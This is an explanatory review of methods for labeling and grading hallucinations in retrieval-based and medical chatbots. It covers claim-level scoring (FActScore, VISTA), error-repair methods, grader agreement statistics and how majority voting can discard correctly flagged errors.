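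A team that can see inside its system could label errors by both symptom and cause. Graders would label the symptoms in a random sample of answers, and engineers would then trace the causes of the bad ones.

### Repairing the earliest failing step

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, use labels by cause to correct individual answers. Their method works on systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, often over several rounds. A small model reads the record of a failed attempt, finds the first step that went wrong and assigns one of four types, each with its own repair:

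| Type | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format error | The answer is right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning error | The evidence was sufficient, but the model drew the wrong conclusion | Reason again from that step with the same evidence |
| Retriever error | A good search query didn't find the evidence | Reword the query and retrieve more text |
| Search error | Bad reasoning led to a bad query | Make a new plan and continue from there |

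The system keeps everything before the failed step. Depending on the setup, it corrected between 12% and 23% of failed answers on average, while starting over corrected between 7% and 17%. It was also faster, taking 308 seconds in one test to process all the failures, compared with 713 seconds for starting over. Most failures remained, however, and some of the corrected answers were easy to fix. About 12% of the failures were format errors, which a human grader might have accepted. The method also requires knowing which answers are wrong, and these tests used reference answers to identify them.

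An error's type seems to matter more than its exact location. On the hardest set of questions, the full method raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. The gain fell to 8.6 points when repairs started from the beginning, and to 6.3 points when every error got the same generic repair. But small mistakes about the type did little harm. The diagnosis model agreed with a larger model's labels for 81.3% of failures. When Jiao and colleagues used the larger model's labels in the remaining 587 cases and repeated the repairs, the success rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of these disagreements were between retriever and search errors, which have similar repairs. For engineers, then, distinguishing two types is worthwhile mainly when it leads to different fixes. Zhang, Peng and Weng, in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation without Taxonomy-based Error Categorization*, go further, proposing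 that such systems can improve without explicit error categories, partly because the categories often fit the errors badly.

The 81.3% also doesn't show that the diagnoses were correct, since the larger model had only read the finished record and had supplied the labels for training the smaller one. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) tested several diagnostic methods on failures whose cause was known. Pothuru and colleagues changed a fact in the evidence at one step of a search, let the system continue, and checked whether each method could find the altered step. When it was the second step, a language model that read the record and had been given the right answer found it in 49% of 51 failures. A method that repaired one step at a time to see whether the answer changed found it in 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simple rule that looks for the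 first step whose evidence lacks the final answer never found it. Pothuru and colleagues call this rule "Doctor-RAG", but it is much cruder than the diagnosis model that Jiao and colleagues trained, so the result doesn't count against their system.

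## A dialogue study: grading one claim at a time

A single label for a whole answer doesn't show how much of the answer is wrong. In the television study, one invented detail was enough for an answer to be labeled a "hallucination". Graders can instead split the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements they can check separately, and label each one. This shows which parts have no support, and graders don't have to choose one label when two sentences contain different errors.

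### FactScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this method into a score that later studies often use or adapt. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and hired freelancers to compare the biographies with Wikipedia. Some freelancers split each biography into claims, starting from a language model's draft. Others labeled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". The score for one answer is

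supported claims ÷ all claims

About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a sentence would have been too large a unit to grade. ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores omissions. It also excludes prompts that a model declines to answer, so a model can improve its score by declining the difficult ones. ChatGPT declined 14% of the time. Every claim has equal weight, as it does in *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. Equal weighting is doubtful for a television manual, since a wrong step in a menu path can leave a customer stuck, while a wrong remark about why a feature is useful probably won't.

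### Two faults in the television study

When Lewis and colleagues used an automated version of FactScore on the television answers, it went wrong in two ways, the first involving numbered lists. The original procedure splits an answer into sentences before a language model extracts the claims. GPT-4o had explained in five numbered steps how to get remote support from Samsung, and the splitting separated some numbers from their steps. The language model then produced 19 claims, including that the contact center's number is 1, that the customer's PIN is 5, and that the sentence didn't provide the steps.

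FactScore marked at least seven claims from one answer false, including "Select [HOME]", "Choose Settings" and "Select Support", which are pieces of a correct menu path. When Lewis and colleagues skipped the sentence splitting, the same answer yielded eight sensible claims. The menu path was now a single claim, which FactScore marked true. Even without errors of this kind, the score depends on how finely the model splits the text, because a wrong menu path could count as one false claim or as three.

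The second fault was that FactScore gave only 0.5 to a correct abstention about turning on the television by voice. It split the reply into two claims, that the section doesn't mention this and that it covers the power button. The first claim probably failed because a manual has no sentence listing what it leaves out. To confirm that claim, a checker has to read the whole passage and find no mention of the topic, but FactScore is designed to look for supporting text. Better splitting wouldn't help, since both claims were already clear.

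### How VISTA labels claims

Lewis and White, who had worked on both the museum guide and the television chatbot, later helped develop a method with more than two labels. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, designed it for conversations in which a chatbot answers from retrieved passages. For each of the chatbot's turns, a language model goes through these steps:

1. It splits the turn into claims, using the earlier conversation to replace words such as "he" and "it" with names. It also lists anything the speaker takes for granted. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" produces two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the speaker knew.
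2. It compares each claim with the retrieved passage and with a store of claims from earlier turns, and decides whether the claim is verified.
3. It chooses one of four reasons for each claim that it couldn't verify.
4. It adds the verified claims and the opinions to the store for later turns.

VISTA's definition of hallucination therefore takes into account earlier turns of the conversation as well as the current passage. In one conversation, a speaker says that Elvis was the king of rock and roll while the current passage is about Michael Jackson. VISTA verifies the claim because an earlier turn had established it.

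An invented reply shows how the labels work. For the earlier question about an antenna and a wall mount, the chatbot had only the manual's section on antennas, which describes an antenna as optional for owners with a cable or satellite box. Suppose the chatbot replies: "You can connect an antenna cable, and you'll need one even with a cable box. The TV has VESA holes for wall mounting, which looks nicer than a stand. I don't know how far it sticks out from the wall."

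| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can connect an antenna cable | Verified | The passage supports it |
| Owners with a cable box need an antenna | Contradicted | The passage has the opposite |
| The TV has VESA holes | Lacking evidence | The passage doesn't mention wall mounting |
| Wall mounting looks nicer than a stand | Out of scope | It is an opinion |
| The chatbot doesn't know how far the TV sticks out | Abstention | It is an admission of not knowing |

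The television graders would label the whole reply "hallucination". It would score 0.2 on FactScore because only one of its five claims is supported, and the honest admission would lower the score as much as the invented holes. VISTA's labels show that the developer has two claims to correct. They also distinguish a contradiction from an invention, which the television study's label did not.

But VISTA has only one label for abstentions. If the passage did give the distance from the wall, the last claim would still be an "abstention", although the chatbot should have answered. The television study's two IDK labels separate the two cases. It's also unclear how a grader using VISTA should label the reply about voice control. In VISTA's worked examples of abstention, the speaker is unsure or doesn't know, and no speaker describes what a passage leaves out.

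### Three students and 888 claims

Lewis and colleagues tested the labels on people by having three linguistics undergraduates label 227 turns from 140 conversations in four existing datasets. The students trained together for an hour, watched a 15-minute video and then worked independently. Each received $200 for under seven hours of work. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, had already split the turns into claims, which the students could edit, delete or add to before labeling them.

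A majority vote decided the final labels. If all three students differed, they discussed the claim until they settled on one. The final set contained 888 claims, or about four per turn:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 418 | 47% |
| Out of scope | 227 | 26% |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24% |
| Abstention | 22 | 2% |
| Contradicted | 8 | 1% |

The shares are calculated from the raw counts and differ slightly from the percentages printed in the paper. They don't measure how often chatbots make each error, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately included 20 conversations in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek-V3, had found an abstention and 20 in which it had found a contradiction. Since the students found only eight contradicted claims in the whole sample, most of the 20 predicted contradictions must have been false alarms.

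### Why an alpha of 0.832 isn't simply better than 0.625

Krippendorff's alpha for the students' labels was 0.832, above the usual 0.80 threshold and well above the television graders' 0.625. Lewis and colleagues calculated it from the original labels, so the later discussions didn't raise it. But the higher alpha isn't evidence that the students were better graders or that VISTA's labels are clearer.

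One reason is that the units differ. The final counts imply chance agreement of about 35%, almost the same as in the television study, so an alpha of 0.832 means that pairs of students agreed on roughly 89% of claims. If their disagreements were independent, two students would agree on all four claims in a turn only about 63% of the time. Graders can therefore agree on most claims and still disagree often about whole answers. This doesn't predict how the students would have done in the television study, because two students who disagree about a claim could still choose the same label for the whole turn.

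Unlike the television graders, the students didn't have to judge whether an answer was complete or well written, or decide which of several errors mattered most. They also read short passages, mostly about general knowledge, while the television graders sometimes had to read long sections of instructions.

The alpha of 0.832 also covers only claims that appeared in more than one student's list in nearly the same words, so it wasn't affected when one student added a claim that the others overlooked. On average, two students' lists had 75% of their combined claims in common. The overlap would probably have been lower if the three students had written their lists from scratch instead of starting from the same machine-made list.

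Lewis and colleagues conclude that splitting answers into claims makes graders more consistent. This is plausible, but they don't report a test in which similar graders labeled the same turns with and without splitting. Keeping the passages and the graders' training the same would make any difference in agreement easier to interpret.

### Disagreements with the older labels

The four datasets already had labels for whether the evidence supported each turn. To compare them with the students' work, Lewis and colleagues counted a turn as verifiable only if every claim in it was verified. The students' labels differed from the older ones for 60 of the 227 turns, or 26.4%:

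| Older label | Students: verifiable | Students: unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | 30 | 52 |
| Unverifiable | 8 | 137 |

The students rejected 52 of the 82 turns that the datasets had accepted (63%), but accepted only 8 of the 145 that the datasets had rejected (6%). In 34 of those 52 turns, they found claims that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. The other 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Of the eight newly accepted turns, six made sense only with the earlier conversation, and clumsy wording may have affected the original labels of the other two.

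The 34 turns are the best evidence that splitting replies into claims helps, because a small invented detail is easier to spot on its own than in a fluent reply. But Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may explain part of the difference. The students had a form with a question about every claim, while the earlier annotators may have been told to judge more loosely.

The rule for combining claims is also very strict, since one unverifiable claim makes the whole turn unverifiable. Although 47% of claims were verified, only 38 of the 227 turns (17%) were verifiable. In one conversation, the chatbot says it is an engineer who knows a little about accounting, and mentions that modern accounting dates from 1494. The passage supports the date but not the speaker's job, so the turn counts as unverifiable. That label makes sense if the chatbot shouldn't invent a career for itself,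 but calling the turn a factual error would be misleading.

### What can get lost in the splitting

Claim labels don't show what an answer leaves out, because graders can only label claims the answer makes. Graders would mark every claim in "Yes, you can adjust the Motion Lighting to reduce the TV's power consumption" as verified, although the customer still doesn't know where the setting is. A non-answer can also pass if everything in it is true. Nugget scoring detects omissions by starting from a list of what the answer should contain.

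Extracting claims can also hide bad English. A language model asked to extract claims from "The TV smells of plastic is normal" would probably write "The smell of plastic is normal", and a grader who saw only that claim would miss the grammatical error.

Splitting an answer into claims may remove a misleading opening. "No, this document does not mention HDR 10" could become one true claim, that the document doesn't mention HDR 10. It could also produce a second claim, that the television doesn't support HDR 10, which lacks evidence. VISTA's instruction to list implied statements makes the second result more likely, but none of its examples of splitting starts with a misleading yes or no.

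VISTA can miss even a plain refusal. Lewis and colleagues ran it on 250 refusals and 250 ordinary replies from another dataset, and it missed 19 of the refusals. In seven of those, the splitting step had left out the refusal itself. One user asked for the social media passwords of young Londoners, and the chatbot apologized and declined. The resulting list of nine claims was mostly about privacy and platform policies and didn't include the chatbot's statement that it couldn't help.

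Checking claims separately can also miss a contradiction. If a speaker mentions a brother who lives in the city and later a brother who lives out of town, the two claims could be about different brothers, unless the conversation makes clear that there is only one. On a dataset of such cases, VISTA running on GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions when it checked claims without the conversation and 86% with it. GPT-5 did about as well (87%) when it judged the whole reply in context, so splitting the reply into claims gave no advantage on this task.

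People still catch unsupported claims that the automatic version misses. GPT-5's labels matched the students' on 82% of the 888 claims, but it accepted 41 of the 213 that lacked evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, accepted 109 of them.

Graders could fill most of these gaps by labeling the claims and then answering a few questions about the original reply, such as whether it answers the customer's question, leaves out a necessary step or begins with a misleading word. This takes longer than choosing one label, but graders keep the detail of claim labels and also judge the whole reply as the customer reads it.

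### How often recent models fail

Tests of newer models also differ in whether they grade answers or claims. FACTS Grounding, a test from Google, grades whole answers. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), a model receives a document and a request that the document can satisfy. Three language models then judge whether the reply addresses the request and whether the document supports the reply. A reply that the document supports still fails if it doesn't address the request. The newer version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the same prompts with updated judges.

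In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported scores for staying with a document of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the newest of the three and had the best average over four kinds of factual test, but it scored lower on this one than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), so it failed about one time in four, though some of those failures may have been non-answers rather than hallucinations.

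*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) graded individual claims in conversations about law, medicine and research. Most of its legal questions came from the study of legal research tools. Models had to cite sources, and an automated judge checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For a fourth subject, programming, the study graded whole responses. Across all four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, 30.2%. Its rate without search was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without.

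The results for research questions show what searching fixes:

| Model | Claims with a bad reference | Claims the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models seldom cited a nonexistent source or got a source's details wrong, but they often cited real sources for claims that weren't in them. A customer who only checks that a link works would miss this error. Fan and colleagues suggest this happens partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

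These rates are high partly because the researchers chose difficult questions, many about obscure material. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human graders' joint verdict on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they hallucinate, has also moved to a larger and harder test, so its older and newer rates aren't directly comparable.

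The rates from FACTS Grounding and *HalluHard* aren't comparable either, even though both are near 30% for some models. If 30% of claims fail and the failures are independent, 83% of answers with five claims contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the worst answers, which would lower that figure, but a 30% failure rate for claims is still much worse than one for answers.

Another test more closely resembles the television study's forum questions, most of which had no answer in the manual. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) scores models separately on finding facts in documents and on answering questions about things that don't exist in them. Given about 128,000 tokens of text, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on finding facts but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about nonexistent things. A small model, Granite-4-Tiny, invented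 answers to 96.3% of them. Most models invented answers more often as the text got longer, so giving a chatbot the whole manual instead of one section could make it less likely to abstain when the manual has no answer.

Newer models have since replaced several of those in these tests, and their rates may be lower.

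## A medical chatbot study: when most graders miss the error

Majority voting catches an error only if most graders notice it. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) examined a case in which most graders missed the error. Their chatbots answered open medical questions without a retrieved passage, so graders judged whether the answers were true rather than whether they were faithful to a source. The study therefore has little bearing on categories such as "partial answer", but it is good evidence on how people find errors and how researchers should combine graders' labels.

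### Searching first, judging second

The questions were about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. A language model drafted them, and a researcher picked those that seemed realistic. Three models then wrote 541 answers. For 140 of these, the researchers had told the model to insert a factual error. They split each answer into sections at the line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer.

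Twenty first-pass graders (medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers) rated each answer as a whole and then went through its sections. A section counted as wrong if it contained a false statement or misrepresented how certain, risky or urgent something was. For 1,741 sections, at least two graders read the text and all of them agreed that it made a claim.

GPT-5 also read the sections and reported possible errors. Its instructions described errors as fairly rare and asked it to be very confident before reporting one. Cecil and Freedman then collected every section that looked doubtful:

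| Why the section was in doubt | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass graders disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| The researchers had asked for an error, but neither the graders nor GPT-5 found one | 35 |
| Every first-pass grader (sometimes there was only one) found an error, but GPT-5 didn't | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Two groups of adjudicators judged these sections. The 21 medical experts earned $130 an hour and relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers earned $30 an hour and had to look for published evidence. Both groups could read the comments explaining each suspected error, but they didn't know which comments came from GPT-5.

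In one case, a parent asked about a teenager's greasy stools, and the chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. GPT-5 objected that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause them. The medical expert first saw no error, but after reading GPT-5's comment changed the verdict to a major error, writing "I was initially wrong". The error is easy to miss because both diseases affect the bowel and Crohn's disease is a possible cause.

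### How much the graders missed

The first-pass graders' alpha was only 0.15 for sections and 0.16 for whole answers. They all agreed on 1,339 of the 1,741 sections, but they agreed that something was wrong in only six of those.

The adjudicators found far more errors than the first-pass graders. Medical experts confirmed an error in 692 of the 834 doubtful sections (83%), and fact-checkers in 596 (71%). Cecil and Freedman also compared each first-pass verdict with each adjudicator's verdict on the same section, giving every section equal weight. In 70% of the comparisons with medical experts, the grader had passed a section that the expert considered wrong, while the reverse happened in under 3%. With fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%.

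The 389 sections that only GPT-5 flagged matter most here, because a review of split votes would have missed them. The paper doesn't give a separate confirmation rate for these sections, but medical experts left 142 sections in the whole pool unconfirmed. Even if all 142 were in this group, the experts confirmed at least 247 of the 389.

A single first-pass grader found about 20% of the sections that were faulty according to the adjudicated labels. GPT-5 found 71% of the faulty sections by the medical experts' labels and 80% by the fact-checkers' labels. These figures overstate GPT-5's performance because its own suggestions helped decide what the adjudicators saw. In fresh runs that weren't used to make that selection, GPT-5 still typically found 67% by the experts' labels and 74% by the fact-checkers', and Gemini 3.5 Flash found 59% and 65%.

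Medical training didn't help the first-pass graders. The professionals found 12% of the sections that the medical experts labeled faulty, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, so these rates aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for the gap is that students and researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while professionals could rely on memory.

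Ratings of whole answers were even less informative. When every section of a short answer was wrong, graders most often rated the whole answer fully accurate.

### High agreement with a low alpha

Pairs of first-pass graders gave a section the same label 85% of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) explains how this happens when one label is rare. The first two columns below are examples from that paper, with "error" as the rarer label in the second. The third is calculated from the medical graders' 13,217 pairs of labels.

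| Per 100 pairs of labels | Errors common | Errors rare | Medical graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark an error | 40 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Both mark no error | 45 | 80 | 82.2 |
| They disagree | 15 | 15 | 15.5 |
| **Agreement** | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50% | 78% | 82% |
| **Agreement corrected for chance** | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| **If one marks an error, how often the other does** | 84% | 40% | 23% |

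The corrected figures are kappa in the first two columns and alpha in the third. The two measures work almost identically here. About 10% of the medical graders' labels were "error", so chance agreement is 0.10² + 0.90², or about 0.82, and alpha is (0.845 − 0.818) ÷ (1 − 0.818), or about 0.15.

Statisticians often treat this drop as a flaw in the measure. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead, which stays close to the raw agreement and gives 0.82 for their second example. By the same formula, the medical graders would score about 0.83, even though they repeated each other's error marks less than a quarter of the time. If the purpose of grading is to find errors, the low alpha is more useful because it reflects how rarely the graders agreed on them.

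The last row of the table is even clearer because it reports agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, following an older suggestion by Cicchetti and Feinstein. For the medical graders, agreement is 23% on errors and 91% on their absence.

### Voting away the one correct mark

Suppose each grader has a 21% chance of finding a particular error, and the graders work independently. The formula for majority votes in the television study then gives three graders an 11% chance of labeling it correctly, about half the chance of one grader alone. If a single mark is enough, the chance rises instead:

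| Number of graders | Error found by majority vote | Error found if one mark is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 51% |
| 5 | 7% | 69% |

Real errors vary in difficulty, so the true percentages would differ.

Agreement figures won't show when a majority vote is discarding correct error marks. If we estimated the medical graders' accuracy from their 85% agreement, as we did for the television graders, each grader would seem to be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of three would seem to be right about 98% of the time. Both numbers are high because most sections were labeled "no error", so even a grader who never marked an error would often be right.

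Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, call the one-mark rule "strict" and use it alongside majority voting to combine crowd workers' labels. Lewis and White used a similar rule for the museum guide. The rule picks up false alarms as well as real errors, but in the medical study the lone marks were mostly right. When a first-pass grader marked an error, medical experts acting as adjudicators agreed 87% of the time, and fact-checkers in the same role agreed 75% of the time.

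Missed errors also distort tests of automatic detectors. Cecil and Freedman first scored GPT-5 on the sections where all graders agreed, using the graders' labels as the answer key. Only 2% of the errors it reported counted as correct, but this rose to 90% with adjudicated labels.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The confirmation rates are probably somewhat too high. The instructions told adjudicators that earlier reviewers had noticed problems in the excerpt. Medical experts found an error in 65% of their initial judgments. Those who saw no error, or who said they would need to do research, then had to judge again assuming the reviewers' comments were correct, and another 20% of judgments changed to an error. The 65% figure is safer, though the experts could also go back and revise their first answers.

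The adjudicators also applied a wider definition of error. First-pass graders didn't have to verify references, while medical experts were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. Among the sections that experts judged wrong, 21% had at least one comment about citations, so some of the errors the graders missed were outside what they had been asked to check.

A second adjudicator often reached a different verdict. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the 114 sections they both judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203. The alphas were low, at about 0.05 and 0.15, this time because "error" was the common label. Verdicts of "no error" were especially unreliable. Both experts found no error in only 2 sections, while in 22 others only one of them found none.

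Some of these disputes come from different ideas of what counts as evidence. One chatbot answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. A first-pass grader objected, and the fact-checker called the claim a fabrication after finding no mention of it on the websites of major clinics, but the medical expert recognized it as a possible complication. A web page of common symptoms needn't list every long-term effect, so the fact-checker's reasoning resembles that of a chatbot that answers "No" because its passage doesn't mention the subject.

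Adjudicators can agree on the label but disagree about the facts. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker called this a major error, citing a hospital leaflet that says many teenagers need 30–50% more than their peers. The medical expert also chose "major error", but because of other mistakes in the section, and thought many children do need two or three times the usual amount. The dataset records both verdicts only as "error".

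The choice of sections for adjudication also limits the results. More than 1,300 sections with claims never reached the adjudicators, nearly all because neither the graders nor GPT-5 had flagged them. These sections may contain errors that everyone missed, so the study can't give a total error rate. It also doesn't show how often adjudicators would "confirm" an error in a section that nobody had flagged. Having the adjudicators review some of these sections would have helped to answer both questions.

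Cecil and Freedman tried their method on another dataset, MedExpert, in which specialists had marked errors in answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the specialists had passed, and medical experts confirmed errors in 51 of them (78%). One error was a claim that bleeding after amniocentesis is normal, when it is a reason to contact a doctor. Others were trivial, such as a claim that patients have their feet in stirrups during the procedure, and the specialists may have left these unmarked on purpose. The experts also reviewed 59 sections that the specialists had marked and GPT-5 had passed. They upheld the specialists' marks in 32 and rejected them in 27.

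### Missed errors with the source in view

Graders of a manual-based chatbot can compare its answers with a text, which gives them an advantage over the medical graders, but they still miss errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked news summaries that earlier annotators had compared with their source articles. A language model suggested further errors, and the researchers accepted or rejected each suggestion. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had considered free of errors, 128 contained at least one.

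Having the source text seems to make adjudication more reliable. When two researchers reviewed the same 150 examples, they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73, far above the medical adjudicators' alphas. They were experts in this task and had worked on it together, which must have helped. They also dropped 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real, so the dataset has fewer unclear cases than ordinary answers would.

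Nahum and colleagues had four language models relabel 640 texts from four datasets, each text paired with a source. Two experts then judged every text on which the models and the original label differed. To guard against the influence of comments, the experts saw neither label and discussed their disagreements only after judging separately. The researchers found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. But the experts sided with the models in only about 28% to 62% of the disputes, well below the confirmation rates in the medical study. The two studies' tasks and models differ too much to attribute the whole gap to blind review, but the gap is a good reason to hide the source of a suspected error from reviewers.

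Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the errors language models most often missed were true details absent from the source. For example, an article mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an unnamed asteroid, and the summary correctly adds the name Ryugu. The model seems to accept the name because it matches what the model learned in training. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced such details with false ones, such as the wrong city for a protest, and GPT-4o then caught 88% of them. A model that helps to search for hallucinations in a retrieval chatbot's answers will therefore be weakest at finding true additions, which count as hallucinations under the television study's rules. Models also reported many omissions as errors, even though they were instructed to check only what the summary said.

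### What a list of errors helps experts see

Graders may miss an error because they never think to look for it. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* with ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. A system retrieved sentences from the papers, and Mixtral, a fairly small open model, wrote the answers. The experts first commented freely on what was wrong, then reviewed the answers again using a list of more than 30 questions, each about a specific kind of error.

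In the free round, only one of the ten experts noticed invented citation details, after spotting mistakes in their own name, even though the experts knew the cited papers better than any hired grader could. With the list, which asks whether the authors, year, title and other details of each citation are correct, eight noticed them. (Eight is the number in the paper's results table, but the text names only five.)

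The list added little for errors that experts look for anyway. All ten had already noticed misread content in the free round, so the list produced no new reports of it. Eight had noticed answers that missed a paper's main point, and the list produced only one more report of that error.

Since the list always came second, some of the improvement could have come from reading the answers twice. But a second reading should have turned up more errors of many kinds, and the improvement was largely confined to citations. The sample is small, and a newer model might invent fewer references. The experts also found the long list tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest software could check citations against digital libraries and leave the errors that require judgment to people.

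For a television manual, a few questions about each reply might provide most of the benefit. Besides looking for missing steps and misleading openings, graders could check whether each menu name appears in the passage, a check that is easy to skip when the answer is fluent.

### When voting is enough

Voting is reasonable when answers are short, graders have the passage in front of them and each grader is likely to notice a given error. The television study meets the first two conditions. It is less certain to meet the third, because Lewis and colleagues report overall agreement but not how often graders flagged the same errors. About 79% of the final labels were "good" or "IDK – good", so graders with an estimated accuracy of 86% overall could still have been right much less often on the faulty answers.

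Researchers can test this before grading starts by giving graders answers with known errors and counting how many errors each grader finds. If graders usually find them, a vote will remove careless mistakes at little cost. If they find fewer than half, the money is better spent on searching for errors and then adjudicating them.

Whether to search for missed errors also depends on how the labels will be used. A company that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can tolerate missed errors if graders miss about the same share in both. The shares may differ if one chatbot writes longer or more polished answers, in which errors are harder to see. A search is easier to justify when the company needs the actual error rate, when the labels will serve as the answer key for an automatic detector, or when one missed error could injure someone.

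For a product manual, the extra work needn't be expensive, because checking a suspected error against a page of instructions doesn't require a doctor. A team could first take a random sample of answers that every grader passed and search them thoroughly, using a model's suggestions and a short list of questions. If the team finds no errors in 60 answers, the share of passed answers with a missed error is probably below 5%, and there is little reason to search the rest.
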